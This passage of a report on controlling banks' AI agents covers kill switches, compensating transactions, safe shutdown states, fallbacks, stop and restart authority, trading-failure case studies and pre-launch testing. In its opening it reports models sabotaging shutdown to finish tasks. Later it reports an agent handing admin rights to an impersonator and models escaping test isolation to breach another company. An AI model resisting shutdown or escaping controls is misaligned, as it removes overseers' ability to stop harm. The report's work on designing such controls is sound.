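Some models may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish their task, even though they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and models resisted at a rate of about 16% in a benchmark with more ordinary ones. But even occasional resistance is a good reason to put the stop in the bank's own checking program, which the agent can't alter.

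For the dispute agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Block refunds at the payment system, because that is where the harm occurs.
2. Switch off automatic restarts and failover.
3. Freeze the job queues and withdraw open approval requests.
4. Revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents.
5. Shut down the agent, keeping its logs.
6. Compare the payment records with the agent's log to find anything that got through.

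### Undoing what the agent has done

A stop prevents further refunds but doesn't correct earlier ones. The bank can cancel a refund that is still in its own queue. Once the money has reached the customer, the bank has to make a new transaction in the other direction, which database engineers call a compensating action. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described how to build long tasks from steps that each have a compensating step. If the task fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

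To reverse the £84 hotel refund, the bank would take back the money, reopen the dispute and withdraw its claim against the hotel. It can't unsend the email telling the customer that her money was on its way. If she has spent the refund, taking it back may push her account into overdraft, and the bank will then have to waive the fee.

Reversing too many refunds is as harmful as reversing too few. The bank pays 209 refunds in the 11 minutes the automatic breaker takes to detect the faulty update and halt the agent, and 52 of them are too large. Reversing all 209 would take money from 157 customers who were entitled to it. The bank needs a record of which model version decided each refund and on what evidence. It would be unwise to let the agent that made the errors find them, and a person should approve the corrections.

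The 52 overpayments, at about £80 each, come to roughly £4,200. A bank might reasonably write off the smaller ones, particularly where the mistake was its own and the recipient is short of money.

### What counts as safe

The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state. Perez compares an agent to a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can release the gas that operators meant to contain. Engineers therefore set the order of shutdown in advance. The right order depends on what the system does.

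A payments system is usually in a safe state when no money is moving and every dispute is either paid and closed or unpaid and open. If each dispute takes the agent two minutes, about 40 are in progress at any time. The software should finish or cancel each one, then check its status against the payment records.

Stopping a fraud screen is more dangerous because card payments continue without it. Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments an hour and one in 1,000 is a £100 fraud. If the bank lets everything through while the screen is off, it loses up to £10,000 an hour. If it blocks everything, 99,900 honest payments fail, including some for fuel and medicine. The safe state must be a simpler screen, such as rules that allow small payments with a card and PIN but ask for extra proof on large online ones. This screen must already be running when the main one stops. *Safe AI Evaluation*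 applies the same principle to any service that must continue, with a trusted replacement taking over before the agent stops.

Whether a clinical tool is safe to switch off may depend on whether it advises or acts. If a hospital turns off software that warns of sepsis, nurses may take the lack of warnings as a sign that patients are fine. The screen should state clearly that warnings are off, and the ward should go back to checking patients on a schedule. When its automation is switched off, an insulin pump should return to a fixed rate set by the patient's doctor, because stopping insulin entirely could put the patient in danger within hours.

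### When the refunds lose their agent

If the bank stops the agent and passes all 1,200 refunds an hour to reviewers who can handle 75, the backlog grows by 1,125 an hour. After a ten-hour day it reaches 11,250, which would take the team 15 working days to clear even with no new claims. After a one-hour stop, clearing the 1,125 refunds takes 75 hours, because the restarted agent holds its normal 60 refunds an hour for review and the team has time for only 15 extra cases an hour.

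Even 75 an hour is optimistic, because it assumes the agent has already gathered the evidence and reviewers need only four minutes per case. If they had to find the hotel's reply themselves and each case took 12 minutes, the team would decide 25 an hour and the backlog would grow by 1,175. This is another reason to remove the agent's permission to pay but let it keep preparing cases, as long as its preparation is sound.

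No bank will keep 75 trained reviewers on standby for a breakdown, so its fallback can't rely only on people. Fixed rules could settle the simplest claims, such as duplicate charges that the merchant admits. If they covered 60% of claims, or 720 an hour, 480 would remain. The reviewers could take 75 of these, so the backlog would grow by 405 an hour. The rules shouldn't depend on the same vendor's AI, because one failure could then disable both.

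The bank could also give some customers provisional credit, which is money in their accounts that the bank has the right to take back. This protects people who can't wait, but the bank would lose some money to fraud. The bank should tell the remaining customers that they will have to wait, and reviewers should treat hardship as a reason to move a claim up the queue.

Once the agent is repaired, most of the backlog should go back to it. At the usual rate of 5%, it would send reviewers only about 20 of the 405 claims left from a one-hour stop. Each claim needs a fresh check first, like any refund that has been held.

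Duffus and May (2026) argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that a kill switch has no practical value if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it. They seem right. The instant shutdown that India's central bank proposed in its draft would have been of little use at a bank whose managers had nothing to replace the agent with.

### The objection to a single red button

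Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, argues in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code* that a kill switch is itself a risk. Taking an AI system offline in the middle of payments, fraud screening or debt collection without a fallback is, he says, an operational incident. He wants banks to slow the system first, then constrain it, then put a person in the loop, and only then stop it completely.

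The objection is sound for the fraud screen and for any system that other services depend on. Graduated stops also make managers more willing to act early, because slowing an agent is easier to justify than shutting it down. But the stages should suit the work. At the example bank, involving a person in every refund would cut output to 75 an hour, which for most customers is close to a full stop.

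Trying the mildest stages first can also cost more than starting with a stronger one. If a manager spends 15 minutes on each of two milder measures that don't affect the fault, the agent makes about 140 more overpayments. She might do better to stop everything while she works out the right scope, then release whatever the fault doesn't affect. If that takes 15 minutes, the full stop would prevent about 71 overpayments, worth £5,700 at £80 each, but would delay 225 customers whose claims the fault doesn't affect. The stop would be worthwhile unless each delay cost more than £25, and a 15-minute delay to a refund costs almost nothing.

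By the same reasoning, the bank should avoid fully stopping the fraud screen, because even a minute without it harms people. Graduation helps the bank choose among the stops it has prepared, but it shouldn't delay a brief full stop that would do little harm.

### Who may stop and who may restart

A stop fails if the person who sees the problem can't order one. After a refinery fire in 2012, California addressed this by giving any refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order it, as Perez describes. The bank could divide authority in a similar way:

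| What stops | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's refunds | Any reviewer | A senior reviewer |
| One tool or kind of claim | The breaker or the shift manager | The shift manager and a risk officer |
| The whole dispute agent | The breaker or the shift manager | The head of disputes and a senior risk officer |
| Every AI system in the bank | A named executive or the deputy on duty | The same executive and the head of risk, one system at a time |

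Duffus and May want a named individual to hold the authority because committees tend to stall when speed matters. That person will sometimes be asleep or on a plane, so every shift needs a deputy with the same authority.

People who have the authority to stop the agent may not use it. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such cases. The bank should promise that nobody will suffer for stopping the agent in good faith.

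The software must also check who is giving the order to stop, because a fraudster would benefit from stopping the bank's fraud screen. In one case Perez recounts, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Restarting should need more approval than stopping because a mistaken restart can do more harm. A needless stop mostly causes delay, which the bank can measure and end, whereas a premature restart repeats a harm the bank already knows about. A growing backlog also puts pressure on the people deciding whether to restart. Somebody outside the disputes team should therefore confirm that the cause is known, that the repair works on the kind of claim that went wrong, and that overpaid customers are being dealt with.

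But if every restart takes a day of meetings, managers will put off stopping. The approval needed for a restart should depend on the cause of the stop as well as its scope. When a breaker trips because an airline has collapsed, and the agent has handled the claims correctly, the shift manager should be able to restart the agent without anyone else's approval. The breaker's settings may also need a temporary change, because an agent working at double speed to clear a backlog pays out about £30,400 in ten minutes instead of £15,200, which could trip the breaker again.

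Regulators have given little help with any of this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping, none of which fully explained when a system may resume. He also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, mostly no one had the legal authority to act in cases of economic harm, while the technical means were mostly missing in cases involving agentic systems. The classification depends on the quality of the models and the incident reports, but it supports treating authority and engineering as separate problems.

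### When a vendor runs the model

A bank that rents its model from a vendor can still block payments at its own gateway, but it can't stop the vendor's other copies of the model, inspect jobs on the vendor's servers or restore a version the vendor has withdrawn. If the vendor runs the whole agent, including its connection to the payment system, the bank may be able to stop it only by revoking the vendor's login. The bank is much safer if it keeps the payment credentials itself and lets the vendor's agent only propose refunds.

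The bank's contract with the vendor has to cover the rest. Duffus and May note that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless the vendor's contract grants it. They recommend terms that require the vendor to give the bank prompt notice of incidents, notice of any change to the model, some visibility into the model and its data, and a warning when complaints suggest a problem with the AI. The dispute agent's contract should also state how quickly the vendor must stop work on its side and how it will prove that nothing is still running.

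A vendor can also stop the model against the bank's wishes. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models on the day of the government's order and restored them worldwide only on 1 July, after training a new safeguard. A bank that relied on either model would have needed its fallback for more than two weeks. Fixed rules and five reviewers could not have handled the dispute agent's workload for that long. At 405 claims an hour, the backlog would have passed 40,000 after ten working days. For an outage like that, the bank needs a second model from another supplier, already tested on the bank's own disputes.

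### How prepared banks are

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) is the most quoted evidence on whether banks can stop their AI systems. In April 2026 the company, which sells compliance software and advice, asked 230 US banking professionals in which one of four areas of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". Of the respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting for AI failures and 34.35% chose model kill-switch protocols. The rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

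Together the two leading answers make up 72.17%, or 166 people, of whom 79 chose kill switches. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* presents this in its title as a finding about what banks lack. The press release from Wolters Kluwer (2026) likewise reports that the 34.35% said kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Respondents weren't asked what their banks lacked. They could choose kill switches because these were the weakest part of a strong programme, or choose reporting even if their bank had no kill switches. The survey also counted people, some of whom may work for the same bank. The results show that many bankers worry about stopping a model, but not how many banks are unable to stop one.

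According to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times, several large and mid-sized US banks have set up teams to check their own systems for the weaknesses behind a July incident. OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No bank had suffered a similar incident.

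Four sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what their internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Four also said banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created, which a simple shutdown misses. Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities.

There is less evidence for the measures closest to a fallback. One source said banks were limiting how long agents can keep working and planning how to continue operations if an agent has to be shut down. One source also said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Reuters did not name any bank that had taken these steps or report any test results.

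## What trading halts and kill switches have shown

Banks have published very little about stopping AI agents in practice, but securities firms have run automatic trading systems with limits and kill switches for decades. When those controls fail badly, regulators investigate and publish a detailed account. These accounts cover only failures, so they can't show how often a limit prevented a loss. They are still the best evidence of how a firm with several safeguards can lose control of its software.

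### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its systems sent unwanted orders into the market for 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out the causes in a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

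According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with an update to SMARS, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The update reused an on/off setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, where the setting still switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

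Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. When Power Peg ran again in 2012, it therefore did not stop when orders were complete. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. In 37 of those stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so the error also affected other investors.

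Knight could have caught the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. It is hard to blame the recipients, because an automatic email with no stated urgency and no named owner looks like many others. Such an email needs a person responsible for answering it, just as a held refund needs a reviewer.

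The firm checked orders for errors before they reached SMARS. But SMARS itself created the bad orders, after the last effective check, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered it.

The problem also showed up almost at once in the account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of others. If those positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a breaker set to trip at that limit could have stopped trading within a second or so. Senior staff saw the positions building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's engineers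 could have built a breaker tied to the limit, since one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies.

The staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. While SMARS was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which allowed Power Peg to start there too. Rolling back is a reasonable response to a bad update, and they had no obvious reason to suspect code from 2003. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Disconnecting first would have lost the firm some business but given them time to find the server they had missed.

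The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the update could have averted the event. That is probably true, but such a check protects only against botched updates. A control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones would have caught multiplied orders, whatever the cause. Knight had already made the mistake of fixing only one cause. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

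### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker had many more working controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger error. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. Two British regulators later fined the firm: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees firms' conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

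According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader did check the size. The field the trader looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields displayed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. If the software had shown an error message instead of using −1 as the price, the trader might have caught the mistake.

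A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which no trader could override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss together with one click. Most of these concerned single stocks, for example because an order exceeded $50 million. One soft block covered the whole basket and had a limit of $100 million, so it should have been the most useful. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it read: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is the total value of the basket.)

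The trader dismissed the soft warnings. A second pop-up showed a total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA traced the orders through the firm's systems. Its rounded values don't add up exactly.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
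| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to trade, then automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Both the blocks and luck limited the damage. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day, so only a small part of each order reached the market in 14 minutes. The algorithm worked like a rate limit on an agent, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

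The hard limits applied to each stock separately. At $2 billion per order, 349 orders could have totalled almost $700 billion without any reaching the limit. A limit on single refunds has the same weakness. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

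Other limits had become too loose. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error it suspended only eight orders. On another system, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, traders changed a limit on the size of their own orders 985 times in just over a year without the approval the firm's policy required.

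The human monitoring was worse than the automatic controls. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the error alone, by noticing a large and growing negative position in a separate risk system.

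Automatic controls suspended 242 of 284 orders from one basket, but nobody treated the suspensions as a sign that the other 42 were probably wrong too. A circuit breaker that counted suspensions could have stopped those 42 as well.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, together more than the trading loss. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, staff had worked through alerts in order of arrival instead of by size, and had noticed a rejected sell order only after the market's closing auction. That error cost $2.7 million.

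### The rules for automated trading

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are in a regulation known as RTS 6, short for regulatory technical standard 6. It is much more specific about stopping than the AI Act. As adopted, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) includes these requirements:

- Kill function: the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.
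- Limits: software must check the price, value and volume of each order before it reaches the market, and cap the number of messages the firm sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Overrides: the firm may send an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk function must verify it and a designated person must authorise it.
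- Alerts: monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.
- Testing: the firm must test algorithms away from live trading before it deploys or substantially updates them. Once a year it must also check that its systems and controls can cope with twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.
- Self-assessment: each year the risk function must write a validation report on the firm's algorithms, governance and continuity plans. Internal auditors must audit the report, and senior managers must approve it.

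The kill function can cancel only orders that haven't yet traded, so it could not have reversed Citigroup's $1.4 billion of sales. Article 14 also requires that the firm be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorder in the market, which is close to a safe state. The rule on repeated executions describes a circuit breaker that must be reset by a person rather than a timer. The rule on overrides is much stricter than Citigroup's soft blocks, which let the person who had made the mistake dismiss the warnings about it.

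The American rule, 15c3-5 or the market access rule, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. The SEC introduced it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A broker's controls must systematically block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders that look wrong in price or size, and orders that seem to be duplicates. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but a limit on the firm's total exposure automatically has much the same effect. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The *Market Access Rule* page from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for that certification.

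Knight was subject to this rule when it failed. Its compliance staff had assessed the firm's controls in 2011, mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under the rule.

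An annual self-assessment under RTS 6 could fail in the same way, because it is easier to inspect the controls a firm has than to notice one it lacks. The bank could instead list each way the dispute agent might overpay and require someone to name the control that would stop it.

Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces European supervisors' 2024 review of trading limits to the 2022 Nordic flash crash, which Citigroup's error set off. The European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, used the results in guidance to national supervisors (ESMA (2026)). According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, the guidance treats trading as algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as an algorithm determines any individual parameter of the order. A firm therefore can't avoid the controls on algorithmic trading by adding a person who clicks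 "approve". Regulators of AI agents would be wise to take the same position.

### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can also halt trading across the whole market. In the United States, they do this when the S&P 500 share index falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all listed shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day whenever it happens.

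Earlier thresholds were set in points of the Dow Jones index, so they represented smaller percentage falls as share prices rose. When the halt was first used, on 27 October 1997, its 350-point threshold amounted to a fall of only about 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the index took less than half an hour to fall another 200 points and reach the second threshold, which closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

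The next market-wide halts came in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index fell by 7% on four days but never by 13%. It closed down 7.6% on 9 March, 9.5% on 12 March, 12% on 16 March and 5.2% on 18 March. An industry working group that included the exchanges concluded a year later that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. This is moderate evidence at best, because the exchanges were judging their own rules, nobody knows what prices would have done without a halt, and on three of the four days the index ended lower than it had been when trading stopped. However, a halt is meant to give buyers time to appear, and it can do that even if prices keep falling.

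China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. From 4 January 2016, a fall of 5% in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January. On the 7th, trading lasted only a minute or two after the first halt, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

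The thresholds were probably too low and too close together. Chinese shares had been volatile throughout 2015, so a 5% fall was not very unusual, and only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure. The first two American thresholds are six points apart. The breaker contributed to the selling, but so did a falling currency and the expectation that a ban on share sales by large shareholders would expire that week.

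The suspected mechanism is the magnet effect, in which traders who fear that a halt will trap them sell sooner and bring the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model a market in which some investors have borrowed to buy shares. These investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt, so they reduce them beforehand, which makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

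The evidence from real markets is less clear. A 2003 study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by David Cho and colleagues found that share prices rose faster as they neared their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. Those limits apply to single stocks and don't halt the whole market. Market-wide halts are so rare that researchers have only a handful of days to study, and investors had other good reasons to sell on all of them. The magnet effect seems plausible, but its size is unknown.

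### A market-wide stop for AI trading

These halts rest on the assumption that people will use the pause to think. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, considered what might happen if AI agents did much of the trading. She said that trading firms still seem to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents respond to an event in the same way, they could make a fall in prices worse.

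The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, using simulations to learn which design features of an agent cause herding. The Bank had already told parliament about its work on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a crash.

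In a news report on the speech, Seers (2026) accurately describes such stops as under consideration, but this could suggest more progress than there has been. Breeden raised the stop as a matter for research and proposed no threshold or legal power. Such a stop would be difficult to design. Halting only AI agents, unlike halting all trading, would require the exchange to know which orders come from them, and it would remove any agents that were buying. Agents might also learn the threshold and sell ahead of it faster than people could. A simulation could test this before any regulator had to choose a threshold.

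Breeden also said that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a person in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. Seers reads this as a change, after years in which British authorities insisted that existing rules were enough.

Her remark about approval is surely right. At Knight's rate of 1,500 trades a second, even a large team could not have read a meaningful share of the trades. But she was talking about approving all actions, so her argument does not count against a queue that holds one refund in twenty.

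### What carries over to AI agents

Several lessons from trading apply to AI systems almost unchanged, and the most useful is to compare what leaves the system with what went in. Suppose the dispute agent pays a customer £84, fails to record it and pays her again. Neither refund exceeds the original charge, so a rule that checks refunds one at a time allows both. The payment system would block the second if it kept its own running total of refunds for each charge, instead of relying on the agent's records. This check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to foresee why the agent might pay twice.

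The bank should also connect its important limits directly to the payment system. At both firms, screens and alerts revealed the problem, but the staff who should have responded did too little or acted too late. Any warning to a reviewer should be short and specific. "This would bring refunds on an £84 charge to £168" is much harder to ignore than a list of 711 lines.

Temporary changes to a limit need an end date. If the bank raises its breaker's limit while the agent clears a backlog, the software should restore the old limit that evening. Otherwise the higher limit may still be in place two years later, as it was at Citigroup.

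China's thresholds suggest that a breaker's levels should be set well apart. If the bank's breaker slowed the agent at an average refund of £95 and stopped it at £100, a fault could push the average past both levels within minutes, and the manager would lose the time the slowdown was meant to give her. The magnet effect seems less likely to matter, because customers can't see the bank's running totals and have little reason to rush. Fraudsters might rush if they learned the limit, so the bank should keep it confidential.

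Other parts of the trading record are a poor guide for AI systems, because an order to buy shares is unusually easy to control. It has a quantity and a price, and software can add up millions of orders in seconds. Many decisions by AI systems have almost none of these features, though refunds have some.

| | Share order | Card refund | Refused health insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What software can add up | Shares and money | Money | Only the number of refusals |
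| How an error comes to light | An unexpected position, often within minutes | A check by a reviewer, or a complaint | An appeal, if the patient makes one |
| How the firm can correct it | Trade the other way, at a cost | Take the money back, if the customer still has it | Pay later, though the patient may already have gone without treatment |

Both trading failures also involved quantities so large that even a crude limit could have caught them. But an agent can do serious harm at normal volumes. If the dispute agent began to refuse honest claims, the bank's payouts would fall, and a breaker set to trip only on high payouts would never trip. The trading record is therefore good evidence for automatic limits on money, but almost no evidence about whether a breaker can catch poor judgement. The bank still needs its random sample to catch poor judgement, and that sample should include refusals.

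Stopping also does less harm in a market. During a 15-minute halt, buyers and sellers wait together, and most lose little. When a hospital halts an agent handling urgent referrals, patients may get worse during the pause. Exchanges can fix the length of a halt in advance because the same pause suits nearly all their users, but a hospital would have to decide how long each kind of referral can safely wait.

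## Testing the controls before go-live

Knight Capital assessed its controls mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked. The bank will learn more if it tries to make its own controls fail before the agent can pay anyone. Mistakes do little harm at that stage, and managers have less reason to explain away a bad result than they will once thousands of customers a day depend on the agent.

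Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, whose VeriWeave system checks agents' proposals against written policy, suggest introducing such checks in four steps:

1. Observe: software records each action in a standard form and blocks nothing.
2. Shadow: the checks also reach decisions, still without blocking anything, and reviewers study where these differ from existing practice.
3. Selective enforcement: the firm lets the checks allow or refuse a few well-understood kinds of action, while people decide the ambiguous ones.
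4. Broad enforcement: the firm extends the checks to more actions once it understands how decisions change, how much review they create and how staff handle incidents.

The paper doesn't follow a firm through these steps, so the sequence is reasonable advice with little evidence behind it. Nothing blocks the agent in the first two steps, which would be dangerous if a new agent could already pay customers. The bank should therefore withhold permission to pay until the third step. It also needs separate tests of whether reviewers catch errors and how quickly a stop takes effect. The table sets out a fuller programme, with pass marks that suit the example.

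| Stage | What it measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Share of refunds held; share of known errors among them; false trips | A known type of fraud that no trigger holds; more than 6% of refunds held |
| Shadow mode | Disagreements with staff; arrivals in each quarter of an hour | More than 75 held refunds an hour for several hours |
| Seeded errors | Catch rate; correct refunds wrongly rejected | A catch rate that may be below 70% |
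| Peak load | Waits and catch rate in the busiest hours | A case that misses a card scheme's deadline; a clear fall in the catch rate |
| Deliberate faults | What happens when part of a control breaks | A payment without the required approval; a fault that alerts nobody |
| Stop drills | Time to halt; whether credentials still work | Any refund more than a minute after the order; any working credential |
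| Fallback exercise | Claims settled per hour without the agent | Urgent claims stuck in the backlog |
| Limited release | Errors and complaints among real customers | Any of the written conditions for withdrawal |

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board advises firms to set thresholds before they see results where possible, though it accepts that this is harder for AI agents. If a bank chooses its pass mark after learning that reviewers caught 62% of errors, it will probably find a reason to set the mark at 60%.

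### Past cases and shadow mode

The bank could replay 12,000 disputes that its staff settled by hand, long enough ago for any appeals to have finished. The agent should get each file as it stood at the time, without later notes that reveal the outcome. Suppose it gets 240 wrong and the triggers hold 60 of those for review. Reviewers could then stop at most a quarter of the errors, and if they catch 70% of the ones they see, they would stop 42, or about one in six. That may be acceptable if the errors outside the queue are small, so the bank should also compare the amounts of money involved in the errors inside and outside it.

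The bank can test the breaker the same way. It can count false trips across the 15,000 ten-minute windows in a year of 250 working days. Engineers can then copy the data, double the partial refunds for one afternoon in the copy, and see how long the breaker takes to react.

The answers used for scoring need to come from people who didn't design the controls. Two independent judges thought Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system had sent 30 test cases to review needlessly. The developers' provisional answers had marked the same 30 for review, so the system would have seemed perfect if scored against those answers. The researchers also locked every system's decisions before the judges finished, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

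A replay can show that a system isn't ready. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business. The model didn't consistently outperform the simpler one already in use, and its training data didn't represent the data it would process in practice. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

In shadow mode, the agent works on today's disputes while staff continue to settle them. This tests it under conditions that old files can't reproduce, such as slow connections, missing replies and the uneven arrival of claims. If the agent and the staff each get 2% wrong and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 470 times a day. Checking every disagreement would take 31 hours of work a day, so the bank should check a random sample. A senior colleague should decide each sampled case without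 knowing which answer came from the agent, because the staff's answer may be the wrong one.

If a breaker does not trip in shadow mode, that is weak evidence that false trips are rare. If no false trips occur in 20 working days, the bank can be 95% confident only that they happen less often than about once every seven working days. If none occur in a replay of 250 days, the bank can be equally confident that they happen less often than about once every 83 working days, provided the old data resemble the new.

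Neither stage shows how customers will respond to the agent. A fraudster, for example, can't learn which stories work on a system that never pays out. Shadow mode is also a poor test of reviewers if they know their decisions have no effect. The bank can fix this by making their decisions on held cases binding while the agent has no access to money.

### Planting errors in the queue

Reviewers should encounter seeded errors during their ordinary work. If the bank gave five reviewers a quiet room and a folder of suspicious refunds, it would measure their performance under ideal conditions, which would probably be better than their usual performance.

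The bank's queue receives 600 cases a day, of which about 60 are wrong without any seeding. Adding 12 seeded errors raises the share of wrong cases from 10% to just under 12% and takes 48 minutes of the team's time. Adding 200 would produce results sooner, but reviewers would see an error every third or fourth case and would probably check more carefully than usual.

Each seeded case has to look real when a reviewer checks it. An invented customer with no card history would stand out, so it is better to copy an old dispute, change the identifying details and build matching records for the reviewer to look up. The errors should include wrong amounts, forged receipts, duplicate refunds and refusals of honest claims. Someone outside the team should choose the errors, because reviewers talk to each other.

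If a reviewer approves a seeded refund, the bank must not send any money. The payment gateway can hold a secret list of seeded cases and discard any that reviewers approve. But a real customer whose claim was listed by mistake would never be paid, so staff should check the list against the seeded cases every day. The software must also leave seeded cases out of the breaker's error count and the agent's training data.

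Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors over five days. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but a sample of 60 leaves a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range of plausible values:

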